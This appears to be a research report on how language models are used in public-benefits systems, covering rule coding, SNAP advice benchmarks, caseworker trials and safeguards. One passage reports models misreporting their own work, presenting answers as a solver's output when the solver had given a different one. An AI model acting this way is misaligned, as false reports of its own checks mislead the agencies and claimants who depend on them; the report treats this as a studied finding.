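The closest recent tests use tax forms and planning law, not benefits. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on turning US tax forms and their instructions into programs. It ran the programs on tax returns that accountants had prepared. The table shows the share of returns each program got entirely right, before and after the model revised it using the results of test runs.

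| Model | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% |

Han and colleagues also developed their own method, which pinpoints the box on the form where a program goes wrong. It raised GPT-5.5 to 95%, but three of the other models did worse with it than with ordinary revision. They contrast its 100% with the 66% that GPT-6 scored without writing a program at all. But GPT-6 also reached 100% with ordinary revision, so most of the gain came from writing and testing code. (They report 51 test returns, although the percentages for code fit a set of 40.)

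Tax forms are easier to turn into code than statutes because the tax authority writes the instructions for ordinary taxpayers and has already settled most questions of interpretation. The researchers also had correct returns to use in repairing the code. An agency coding a new rule, such as the Medicaid work requirement, has no such examples until its staff work out the answers.

Results were much worse when a model started from the law itself. In *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, Graus (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to rebuild 95 decision programs from the relevant articles of law. The programs came from a Dutch government website that tells people whether they need a permit, for example to build a wind turbine. Graus could test 58 of the programs by running the original and the copy on the same inputs. Even when GPT-5.1 was given the questions each program should ask and the kinds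 of result it could give, the copies matched the originals in only 51% to 53% of cases on average.

Results varied widely around the average. Graus had the model make five attempts at each program, with a different example to follow each time. For a third of the programs, the best attempt matched the original completely. The copy of one program, about wind turbine noise, had nearly the same structure as the original but gave the same answer only 30% of the time.

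Part of the gap between the two studies may be due to the model. Graus used GPT-5.1, which is older than GPT-6, and switched off its step-by-step reasoning. The test also gave rare combinations of facts the same weight as common ones.

Other studies report high scores for easier tasks. In Singhal and Breaux (2025), *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, model-written code for 13 state data breach laws passed 89.4% of the tests. But those tests checked whether the code recorded each part of a provision, such as who must act and under what conditions, not whether it would decide a case correctly.

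### Loud and quiet errors

*Unreliable in Practice* (2026) analysed 86,726 loud errors, which stop a program from running, in code from seven models. It did not cover programs that ran but gave wrong answers. These quiet errors are more dangerous for a benefits agency, because the program can apply the wrong rule and programmers are less likely to notice than if it had crashed.

Suppose the law tells an agency to ignore the first $400 of a person's monthly earnings during the first 12 months of a job. The full benefit is $600 a month, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings that counts. A model writes:

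```
counted_earnings = max(0, earnings - 400)
```

This line subtracts $400 and never lets the result fall below zero. It runs and looks sensible, but it leaves out the 12-month limit. For someone who earns $1,000 a month, the results are:

| | Legal test | Coded rule |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings that count in month 6 | $600 | $600 |
| Benefit in month 6 | $300 | $300 |
| Earnings that count in month 18 | $1,000 | $600 |
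| Benefit in month 18 | $100 | $300 |

From month 13 the agency overpays this person by $200 a month. If it notices a year later, it may ask for $2,400 back, even though the person reported everything correctly. Testing the program on a new employee or someone without a job would not reveal the error. Since the program does not use the job's start date, the designers might also leave it off the application form. The agency would then struggle to find the other people it had overpaid.

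*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) gives examples of code that GPT-4 wrote in January 2024. One rule required a secretary to write down whatever the manager had to do. In its own test, GPT-4 wrote that Dave was not a manager, so Laura should have no duty to record his tasks. The program assigned her that duty anyway because it never checked whether Dave was a manager.

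Three of the four translations ran but applied the wrong rule. GPT-4 also tended not to specify when a rule applied unless the request insisted on it. Wiles had accepted all three faulty programs and found the errors only while preparing the paper. A test of four sentences on one old model can't establish an error rate, but it does show how easily a motivated reader can miss errors in such code.

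Newer models also write programs that run but do not follow their instructions. *MintEval* (2026) tested whether models could program trading strategies from written instructions. Of the programs that ran, 27.5% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 did not behave as instructed, compared with 73.6% of those by the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 then compared the code with the instructions and approved every program it judged, including all the faulty ones. Sonnet 4 is an older model, so a current one might review code better, and results for trading rules may not apply to law. But the researchers found the errors by running each program against a correct version, which is more dependable than reading the code.

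### Does the code stay faithful to the law?

There is usually no correct coded version of a statute to compare a translation against. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tested a check that does not need one. A model translates a legal rule into formal logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. A solver, a program that tests logical formulas, then checks whether the two logical versions are equivalent. If they differ, the meaning changed in at least one of the translations.

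A test of this approach used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. At first the two versions agreed for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After up to three rounds of repair, agreement rose to 79% to 86%. It reached 91% for traffic law and 95% for wildlife law when Claude diagnosed the faults in GPT's translations.

The rules that were hard to repair often contained exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on another fact. For example, a model might restate an exception in English as an ordinary statement, then write code that does the opposite of the original rule. Benefit laws contain many such provisions, as Colorado's programmers found.

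One of the researchers also compared 25 of Claude's translations with the original rules. Twenty-one were faithful, and four had a detail wrong, such as a limit or a qualification. The study calls such errors minor, but a wrong income limit in a benefit law can change whether someone gets paid.

The check can also miss omissions. If the first translation drops the 12-month limit from the earnings rule, the English version and the second translation will lack it too. The two logical versions will then match, even though both differ from the law.

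In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to translate clauses from confidentiality agreements, and statements about them, into code. A solver could then use the code to decide whether each clause supported the statement about it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all the code was usable after up to three repairs, but 25.5% of the answers were wrong. Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about the right answer, since the two people who labelled the examples disagreed on 19% of them. The models also added obligations that did not appear in the clauses, although the instructions had invited them to state background assumptions.

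Wang and colleagues then told the models to run the solver themselves and report its answer. All five sometimes presented an answer as the solver's when the real solver gave a different one. The rate was 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6% if invalid inputs are left out. An agency should therefore run its own tests instead of relying on a model's report that the code has passed.

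### Whose reading of the law?

If a source misstates the law, code that translates it perfectly will too. A model given Robodebt's specification could have coded income averaging without error, and one given Pennsylvania's outdated policy manual could have repeated the manual's mistake. The same problem arises if an agency uses a model to convert old software into a modern programming language, because an accurate conversion preserves any wrong rules in the original.

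A model may also settle an unclear point without flagging it, as the programmers in the bankruptcy experiment did with "undue hardship". A model could refer the phrase to a lawyer, but only if someone designs the process to pause for the lawyer's answer.

Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, shows that the results of coding a law can depend on how an unclear provision is read. When South Korea changed its definition of a small or medium-sized company in 2015, companies that no longer qualified could keep the status until March 2018. The law was unclear about whether they then got a further three-year grace period. Bae coded the reading without the grace period and compared the results with what listed companies had reported about themselves. The two readings gave different answers for 189 annual reports, and Bae's reading matched 130 of them. This supports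 Bae's reading but does not settle the question.

The temporary rule was easy to overlook because it appeared in notes at the end of the decree. Including it raised the code's agreement with the companies' reports from 83–86% to 89–90%. Benefit agencies face similar problems when they review old payments, because they have to apply the law of the time. Bae cites a study of Chinese court cases in which nine models leaned strongly towards the newer law.

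Bae argues more broadly that researchers often grade a model's code against their own reading of the law, which rewards the model for sharing their mistakes. Four models also wrote code for the Korean rules, and Bae's method of supplying the relevant provisions seemed to help three of them more when the code was graded against Bae's own version than against the companies' reports. Part of that difference comes from the test's design, but it is a reason to be careful with published accuracy figures.

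Independent records show what people did, which may not be what the law required. If someone had graded programs against Centrelink's Robodebt decisions, a program that averaged income would have scored higher than one that followed the statute.

### Checking a whole system

Models could also help agencies find errors people have made. A model could write a second coded version of the rules directly from the statute. Testers would run both versions on thousands of invented households, and lawyers would examine the cases where the results differed. Escher and Banovic did something similar for one website, using code they had written themselves. None of the agencies in these cases compared its whole system with the statute in this way.

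Using a language model to check benefit code is safer than using it to write the live code. A misreading of the statute during a check wastes some of a lawyer's time, but the same mistake in the live system can cost claimants money.

Accuracy still matters because lawyers can investigate only so many false alarms. At the accuracy Graus found, about half of the comparisons would show a difference even if the live system had no errors. GPT-6's results on tax forms suggest that clearly written rules would produce far fewer false alarms. The check would also miss any mistake that both versions shared, so the model should not work from the manual that the live code is based on.

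Some research already uses models to look for faults in the law itself. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used GPT-4o to help translate parts of the US tax code into logical rules. Running those rules in separate software worked better for finding contradictions than giving them back to GPT-4o. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme expect that models may eventually help encode entire legal systems. Lawmakers could then see more quickly how an amendment would affect government revenue.

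### Government use in 2026

There is little public evidence that agencies are using language models to write the eligibility rules in live benefit systems. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that states are increasingly using AI in safety-net programmes, partly because of the 2025 budget law, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Its examples include chatbots that answer questions about Medicaid, which is different from writing eligibility rules.

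Deloitte says a state health and human services agency used Deloitte's AI tools to build working prototypes while modernising a system, so that administrators could see the likely result sooner. This is a vendor's account of an unnamed customer, and the prototypes it describes do not decide anyone's benefits.

Governments have also published some laws as code without using language models. France has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, and New South Wales translated a gaming regulation into code in 2020. Most such work is still at the pilot stage, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

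When the Georgetown report came out, no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source, so outsiders could look for unnoticed errors only by testing, as Escher and Banovic did.

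## Using language models to advise caseworkers and claimants

Few agencies appear to let language models write live eligibility rules, but caseworkers and claimants already ask models what the rules are. A wrong answer can keep someone from getting a benefit even though the coded rule hasn't changed, because a person who reads that they don't qualify may never apply.

Language models have four main uses in benefits work. Caseworkers ask them about policy, for example whether a client must report a cash gift from a relative. Claimants ask similar questions through an agency's chatbot or a general one such as ChatGPT. Models can also read the payslips and other documents that people send in, and draft decisions for an official to approve.

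### Giving the model the policy text

A model learns from text collected up to a certain date, but benefit rules keep changing. Chatbots for benefits work therefore often use retrieval, in which software looks up current policy and gives it to the model along with the question.

New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Chatbot for NJ SNAP Services* describes how its chatbot works. The software divides the text of a website into chunks. When someone asks a question, the software finds the chunk that fits best and sends it with the question to an OpenAI model. The model generates an answer in the user's language, and the user can trace the answer to a passage on the website.

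The reply can still be wrong if the software misses a relevant part of the policy. Suppose a healthy 40-year-old asks whether bus fares to the doctor count as a deduction for SNAP. One chunk of the policy says that people can deduct the cost of travel to medical appointments, and another says that only elderly or disabled people can deduct medical costs. If the software finds only the first chunk, the model will probably answer yes, incorrectly, and cite a real passage.

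The policy text may also be out of date, or the model may misread it. A citation helps only if someone opens the source. Deloitte's Australian review, for example, included invented references.

In one test, official documents raised the share of tax returns that GPT-6 Astra got entirely right by 7.3 percentage points, according to DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University.

### How well models answer SNAP questions

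The most detailed public test is *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models. It has 459 questions about SNAP covering all fifty states, Guam and the Virgin Islands, and uses 230 of them for its published scores. For each question, policy experts approved a list of points that a reliable answer should cover, about seven on average.

The model under test can search the web and ask follow-up questions. A second model plays the claimant, and a third marks the conversation against the experts' list. These are some of the scores from October 2026:

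| Model | Score | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.93% | 30 minutes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.90% | 48 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.64% | 80 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 68.20% | 7 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65.29% | 3 minutes |

Claude Opus 5 had the best score of the fifty models listed. But a caseworker with a client on the phone can't wait half an hour for an answer, so the accuracy caseworkers get in practice may be closer to the scores at the bottom of this table.

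The score is the share of the experts' points that a model covered, not the share of questions it answered correctly. Vals AI itself treated the two as the same in its summary of the test's first version, writing that a score of 71.7% meant claimants got incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time.

In one published example, a person in Missouri asks how long leftover benefits stay on their card after they stop qualifying. According to the experts, Missouri removes each deposit 274 days after issuing it, even if the person uses the card. The model identified the two methods that federal law allows but could not determine which one Missouri uses, partly because the state's policy memos are behind a password. Its answer disclosed this and advised the person to spend each deposit within nine months. That answer is incomplete, but anyone who followed it would keep their money. An answer that covers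 six of seven points could still be wrong about the one that decides whether the person qualifies.

The marking model also made errors. Its judgments matched the experts' on 100 of the 124 points checked. It rejected 15 points that the experts accepted and accepted 7 that they rejected, so it was slightly too strict. The check covered only twenty answers, too few to use for correcting the published scores.

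In June, Vals AI also tested its models with and without web search and follow-up questions. The average scores were:

| | One reply only | Follow-up questions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 28.2% | 52.7% |
| Web search | 32.7% | 58.4% |

Follow-up questions probably help because the right answer often depends on something the claimant didn't think to mention, such as a disability. How much they help is less certain. In the first version of the test, follow-up questions without web search added only about 7 points, roughly as much as web search alone.

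Models did worst on local office procedures, recent changes in the law and questions that combined several rules. They scored about 41% on questions about fraud and about 41% on questions about denials, where claimants most need a correct answer, but the test had only six questions about fraud and three about denials.

Vals AI concludes that the bottleneck is data, because agencies keep much of their guidance private. The Missouri example supports this. But the choice of model clearly matters too, since October scores ranged from 41% to 77% among models with the same web access.

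### Calculating the amount

Many people want to know how much they will get. PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* gives a model the details of a household and asks it to calculate various taxes and benefits under 2026 rules, without any tools. The reference answers come from PolicyEngine's own software for calculating taxes and benefits. PolicyEngine warns that these answers are "not administrative truth", so an agency might calculate a different amount.

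The developer MaxGhenis (2026), in *PolicyBench v2*, reported results from February 2026 for 100 households and 14 items, including SNAP, Medicaid and income tax:

| Model | Answers within 10%, no tools | With PolicyEngine's calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.1% | 100% |

Newer models may do better without tools. But the 10% margin is generous. If the correct benefit were $300, an answer of $270 would pass. A family that budgeted on an estimate $30 too high would be short every month.

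The 100% scores are limited evidence of how the models would perform in a real conversation, where they would have to collect the right facts and report the result correctly. The reference answers came from the same calculator the models used. The test also recorded the calculator's output instead of the model's reply, and its software could fill in household details the model left out.

Using a calculator is still a sensible design. The model handles the conversation, while the calculator applies a coded rule that gives the same result every time and that outsiders can test. But if the coded rule is wrong, the model will pass on a wrong amount.

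### What caseworkers do with a suggestion

A chatbot's accuracy does not show how well a caseworker will do with its help. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such help in a randomised trial, reported in *LLMs in social services*. One of the researchers works for Nava Labs, which built the chatbot that inspired the study.

They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP and was asked not to look anything up. The questions were deliberately difficult and were based on mistakes that federal reviewers find in real cases.

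A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers had chosen the suggestions in advance so they could control how many were wrong. The suggestions were right 53% of the time for some caseworkers and always right for others.

The control group got 49% right. Caseworkers with a chatbot averaged 70%, and those whose chatbot was at least 96% accurate averaged 76%. The researchers then compared answers to the 35 questions for which some participants had seen a wrong suggestion:

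| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Overall, a correct suggestion nearly doubled caseworkers' accuracy and a wrong one halved it. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they misled many caseworkers who would otherwise have known the answer.

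These figures imply that a chatbot would help caseworkers on hard questions if it were right more than about 17% of the time, because they knew so little to begin with. On easy questions, it would have to be right more than about 81% of the time, though this estimate is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. A chatbot that is useful for unusual cases could therefore still make routine advice worse.

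Caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, but because they could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one, they also rejected good advice. Even with a perfect chatbot, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. The typical question took about as long with the chatbot (37 seconds) as without it (38 seconds).

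The trial probably makes chatbots look more useful than they are in practice, because experts had picked clear, relevant suggestions and nobody had to work out what to ask. It may also understate what caseworkers can do without a chatbot, since in real life they can check a manual or ask a colleague. These caseworkers advise applicants and don't decide claims, so officials who specialise in SNAP might spot more wrong suggestions.

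Nava's chatbot scored 85% on a sample of the multiple-choice questions and 76% when it answered the same questions in its own words. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, entering an average of 14 questions each, about one a week. Use fell over time. According to Nava PBC, some caseworkers forgot about the chatbot, and others feared that its rules were out of date. They wanted each answer to show when its information was last updated.

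### Pilots for caseworkers

In May 2026 Code for America, a non-profit that works on government technology, announced a partnership with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The partnership's first pilot, according to Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership*, is the SNAP Policy Navigator, which is meant to give caseworkers up-to-date federal, state and county policy. The two organisations also plan tools for reviewing documents and drafting messages to recipients, according to Route Fifty's *Anthropic and nonprofit partner to streamline benefits administration with AI* (2026).

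Code for America promises caseworkers "accurate, reliable, and real-time" information, but does not appear to have published any accuracy figures. Government Technology (2026) noted that the announcement did not say how long the pilot would last. Including county policy is promising because general-purpose models struggle with local procedures, but the policy information will be hard to keep current.

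Maryland processes more than 150,000 documents a month by hand for its assistance programmes. It plans to use Claude to read them, and Anthropic says caseworkers will use it to verify documents and check people's eligibility. An unnoticed error rate of 1% would mean more than 1,500 misread documents a month. Such mistakes can be hard to spot later. If a model copies the pay from a payslip correctly but records a monthly total as a fortnightly one, the eligibility software will calculate the wrong benefit even if it applies every rule correctly.

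### Drafting appeal decisions in Nevada

Nevada has gone further, using a Google system to draft rulings on unemployment appeals for an official to check. The system reviews the hearing transcript and applies state law. It retrieves material from a database of Nevada's unemployment law and earlier appeal decisions, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

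Nevada had been considering an AI tool for unemployment appeals since summer 2024, but delayed it because it was less accurate than officials wanted. By March 2026 the state was rolling it out at a total cost of $2.6 million, according to an Associated Press report in Arab Times, *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026). Carson Now reported that officials planned to start using it within weeks.

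Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) reports early estimates that Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The state and Google later said it had made the process four times quicker, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). They said this almost a year before the rollout, so the figure presumably came from trials. Five minutes is barely enough to read a draft ruling, but four times quicker would mean about 45 minutes, enough to compare the draft with the main evidence.

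The agency says a person must verify the tool's work, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Human review did not prevent wrong decisions in Colorado or Michigan, and the Los Angeles trial is another reason to doubt that it will in Nevada. Still, an appeals official who has heard the evidence is better placed to spot a mistake than someone answering a quiz question.

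Using earlier decisions as source material can help the tool treat similar cases alike, but if officials misread the law in the past, the tool may repeat their mistake in new rulings. Claimants are supposed to be able to get such mistakes corrected on appeal.

*Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion article in The Nevada Independent, objects that claimants can't opt out and may not know the state is using AI on their case. Nevada could answer both objections and keep the tool by telling claimants about it and offering them a ruling written by a person.

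### How a model's mistakes differ from a coded rule's

Robodebt's software always gave the same wrong result for the same facts, so anyone who knew the formula could work out a debt by hand. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the question or the model's settings. Gosciak and colleagues note that chatbots generally say a cash gift counts as income for SNAP, but can also say that nobody needs to report it.

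Wrong advice from a language model can be harder to trace than an error in a coded rule. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 cases and its software wrongly rejects all 500 families with a stepchild. Programmers can correct the rule and search for those families. If a model instead gives wrong advice in 500 scattered cases, those cases may share no feature to search for. The agency would have to recheck all 10,000, which is possible only if it kept the questions and answers.

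Models can also make the same mistake repeatedly. Propel, which makes an app for SNAP recipients, asked models whether someone with $10,000 in savings was eligible. In *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions*, Propel reports that earlier models tended to answer "probably not", although 37 states and Washington, D.C., had no limit on savings. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered correctly. People who believed the earlier answer would never have applied, so they would have had no decision to appeal.

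Language models also differ from ordinary software in how their results can be explained. In ordinary software, the steps in the code produce the result. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates its answer, so the explanation may not reflect what produced the answer. For example, the models that Wang and colleagues tested sometimes attributed an answer to a solver that had given a different one. In an appeal, a claimant might disprove every reason in the ruling without addressing what led the model to its conclusion.

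In practice, claimants often could not find out how the older systems worked either. Arkansas officials could not explain their formula, and Idaho kept its formula secret. But a court could order Idaho to release the formula, and an expert could then check it. Even if the billions of numbers inside a language model were released, a claimant could not use them to find out why it drafted a refusal.

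### Compared with the help people get now

Human advice is also inconsistent. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a SNAP applicant wondered whether a caseworker would treat money borrowed from a relative as a loan or as income. Nava's chatbot did much better on the Los Angeles questions than the unaided caseworkers, but it could use policy documents and the caseworkers had been asked not to. Public Benefits Bench has no comparable score for people.

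For many claimants, the alternative to a chatbot is a phone queue. In the Missouri case that Daw and colleagues studied, callers abandoned about 54.5% of calls across the state's SNAP call centres. One plaintiff had called ten times in three days. The state had 200 to 300 staff for several kinds of work and estimated that it needed more than 400 just to answer calls promptly. People who hung up often called back, which made the queue longer.

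A chatbot that answered simple questions could shorten that queue, even for people who never used it. But some people who got wrong answers would call back with a bigger problem. A chatbot also could not have conducted the interviews Missouri's applicants were waiting for, because federal rules reserve eligibility work in SNAP call centres for public employees hired on merit.

The case for chatbots is therefore strongest where people would otherwise get no answer, or where caseworkers rarely know the answer. It is weaker for drafting decisions to refuse or end a benefit, because an official would otherwise examine the file, and the claimant is harmed if that official approves a bad draft.

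## Which safeguards would have caught these errors

Most of the agencies in these cases already had lawyers, testers, reviewers and an appeal process. The table shows how well eight safeguards would probably have worked if the agencies had applied them properly.

| Safeguard | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Legal sign-off before launch | Robodebt, Michigan, automatic cancellations | Tennessee, Dutch childcare benefit, divided wages |
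| Published rules as code | Robodebt, Michigan, Medicaid renewals | Tennessee, divided wages |
| Test cases from lawyers and advisers | Robodebt, Michigan, Medicaid renewals, automatic cancellations, Arkansas's coding errors | Tennessee, Dutch childcare benefit |
| Human review with power to override | Robodebt, Michigan, automatic cancellations, some cuts in Arkansas and Idaho | Tennessee, divided wages |
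| Letters that give the facts and the rule | Robodebt, Tennessee, Medicaid renewals | Automatic cancellations, Dutch childcare benefit |
| Random audits against the statute | Robodebt, Michigan, Tennessee, Medicaid renewals, automatic cancellations | Dutch childcare benefit |
| Pausing when appeals succeed | Robodebt, Tennessee | Arkansas, Medicaid renewals |
| Independent regulator | Medicaid renewals, Michigan | Robodebt, Dutch childcare benefit |

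None of the eight would reliably have stopped the Dutch rule while the country's highest court for these disputes approved it.

### Legal sign-off

Before an agency builds a system, its lawyers can compare the proposed rule with the statute. Australia has a similar check for new laws. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a computer may make an administrative decision under legislation only if the legislation expressly allows it. Officials must consult the Attorney-General's Department before requesting such a provision. Senate committees then check whether the system could restrict an official's discretion by applying fixed criteria inflexibly (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, 2026).

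That describes the automatic cancellations almost exactly. But the employment department might not have raised the question, because it believed its 2022 bill only supported existing practice.

Lawyers gave the right warning about Robodebt in 2014, but officials left it out of the Cabinet proposal. Legal sign-off would have stopped the scheme only if the advice had to accompany the proposal, as the Royal Commission later recommended. In Tennessee, lawyers could have approved every business rule and still missed the data that failed to load. Nobody would have asked lawyers about dividing wages, because staff had used that method for decades and no new project prompted a review.

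### Published rules as code

Under the "rules as code" approach, a government publishes its legal rules in an official form that computers can run and outsiders can test. Supporters want officials to write the code while they draft the law, when they can still fix an unclear provision.

If Australia had published Robodebt's calculation, a student could have entered wages for half the year and seen a false debt appear. If the Medicaid renewal rules had been public, a children's charity could have tested them on a family whose members had two different income limits. Idaho kept its formula secret, but people would have needed the data as well as the formula to learn that it was based on 733 records.

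The published code has to match the software in use. Arkansas's contractor installed a different version of the formula from the one the state intended, and publishing the intended version would have revealed this only to someone who compared it with real decisions. Publication can also help people evade fraud checks, which is a fair reason to withhold some details of a risk model but not to hide the conditions for getting a benefit.

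Rules that require discretion are harder to publish as code, because a phrase such as "undue hardship" has no formula. If programmers invent one, officials may start treating it as the law.

### Test cases from lawyers and advisers

Some agencies already test software on invented cases, with answers worked out from the law. Claimants' advisers could help write these because they know which cases go wrong. A single example could have exposed several of the errors:

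| Case | Example that would have shown the error |
|---|---|
| Robodebt | A student who earned wages for only half the year |
| Michigan | A worker who reported the wrong wages by mistake |
| Medicaid renewals | A mother over her income limit with a son under his |
| Automatic cancellations | A job-seeker with no excuse whom an official wants to spare |
| Arkansas | A person with cerebral palsy whose care group an expert has worked out |

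Tests using invented cases would have missed Tennessee's loading fault. To catch it, testers would also have needed to trace real records from the old system into the new one.

Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub's *A Technical Guide for States to Reduce Procedural Terminations* (2026) applies this approach to the Medicaid work requirement, which the guide opposes. It recommends that states consult enrollees and advocates while the design is still easy to change, and test mock-ups of letters and screens. For example, if programmers let each person claim only one exemption, someone with a permanent disability might get a temporary exemption and have to prove their disability again later.

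Early testing can work, as it did in Missouri. Advocates and the research group Upturn informally audited the state's proposed formula for home care and found significant unintended effects, which the state reduced before launch. In Arkansas, people discovered similar problems when they lost hours of care.

### Human review

A reviewer can catch an error only if they have the relevant facts, time to consider them and the power to change the result. Tennessee's workers did not consistently look for the missing indicators, the officer on the case was not allowed to use Amato's fortnightly reports, and Michigan's staff applied the same logic trees as the software.

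Staff who could change the system's result often did. In Idaho, they raised most of the budgets they reconsidered, until the state abolished these reviews.

Australia has since repeated Idaho's mistake in its aged care system. In November 2025, it made the Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory. Assessors collect information about an older person, and the tool assigns a funding level that the assessors cannot override. Some people whose health had declined were given less support when they asked to be reassessed. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

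The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

Proper review is expensive, and Robodebt's planned savings depended on avoiding it. An agency can reduce the cost by reviewing only decisions that would harm someone, since wrongly renewing a benefit does less damage than wrongly cancelling it.

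### Letters that give the facts and the rule

Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub recommends that letters include the data the agency used, where it came from and how it was used. The department would then have told Amato that it assumed she earned A$949.05 in every fortnight. In Tennessee, a letter naming the Pickle category would have made the mistake in Michael Hill's case easier to spot.

Letters fail when they go to an old address, as Amato's did. They also work only if the reader recognises a legal error. A job-seeker whose payment the software cancelled could have read an accurate account of the missed appointments without learning that an official had the power not to cancel the payment.

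### A computer check on California's letters

*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) tested software that checks whether the reason given in a decision letter fits the law. The test used CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, translated the state's regulations into logical rules and labelled each with its section number. It then translated the county's stated reason in the same way. A logic solver checked whether the reason, the facts and the decision were consistent with one another under the rules.

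In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high. He lived alone, earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit. The total, $2,678.41, was above the $2,082 limit the researchers used, so the solver found the explanation consistent. When they changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the same reason, the solver found a contradiction and identified the section on income limits.

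The researchers used 50 cases from appeal hearings, ten each about income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They also reversed the decision in each case, which gave them 100 versions to test. The software classified about 98% correctly, and its only errors concerned student status. It was less accurate at identifying the section involved. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and irrelevant sections, it scored 0.83 for citizenship cases but 0.51 for income cases.

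These contradictions were much easier to spot than real errors. An agency is unlikely to write, for example, that a man qualifies because he earns too much. The test also used explanations reconstructed from hearing decisions rather than the original letters.

A letter based on the wrong income could pass the check if the software received the same wrong figure. An invented reason for refusal could also pass, because it need not contradict any rule. The check might have flagged Michigan's fraud letters if its rules required evidence of intent. It could easily have passed Hill's letter, since his income was above the limit for the category TennCare had used.

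Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla accept that their rules do not cover the whole law, and that a contradiction means the explanation is inadequate, not that the person qualifies. An agency could still use such a check to find letters with inadequate explanations before sending them.

### Random audits against the statute

In a random audit, reviewers choose cases by chance and decide each one again from the statute and fresh evidence. This covers people who never appeal. The audit must include refusals and cancellations as well as payments, and reviewers must not rely on the business rules they are checking.

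A random sample of 300 cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one error if the error affects 1% of cases, but only about a 26% chance if it affects 0.1%. Most Tennessee enrollees were not in the small disability categories, so the state would have needed a separate sample of people who had lost SSI.

### A simulation of AI review in SNAP

SNAP's random audits produce a payment error rate for each state, the total overpaid and underpaid as a share of all benefits. Under the 2025 law that also created the Medicaid work requirement, a state with a rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its SNAP benefit costs from October 2027. This could cost some states more than $1 billion a year. A Senate committee has backed a farm bill that would delay the change.

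States can lower error rates by having experienced staff check cases before paying. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates two ways to choose what to check. In one, a statistical model ranks households by risk of error, and staff search parts of the highest-risk files. In the other, a language model reads every file and flags discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip.

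The simulation used federal audit data for 48 states and Washington, D.C. It trained the risk model on 2022 and 2023 and tested it on 2024. No language model read any files. Instead, the simulation assumed how well one would do:

| | Risk scores | AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| Time per check | 10 minutes for each part of a file | 5 minutes for each flag |
| Chance that staff fix an error they check | 50% | 80% |
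| Errors the method can find | Any in the parts checked | 80% of those visible in the file |
| False alarms | Many files have no error | 20% of flags |
| Places brought below 6%, out of 27 | 25 | 19 |

Combining the methods brought 26 of the 27 places below 6%. Where risk scores alone and the combined methods both worked, using risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much. The reviews generally cost far less than the smallest penalty a state would face.

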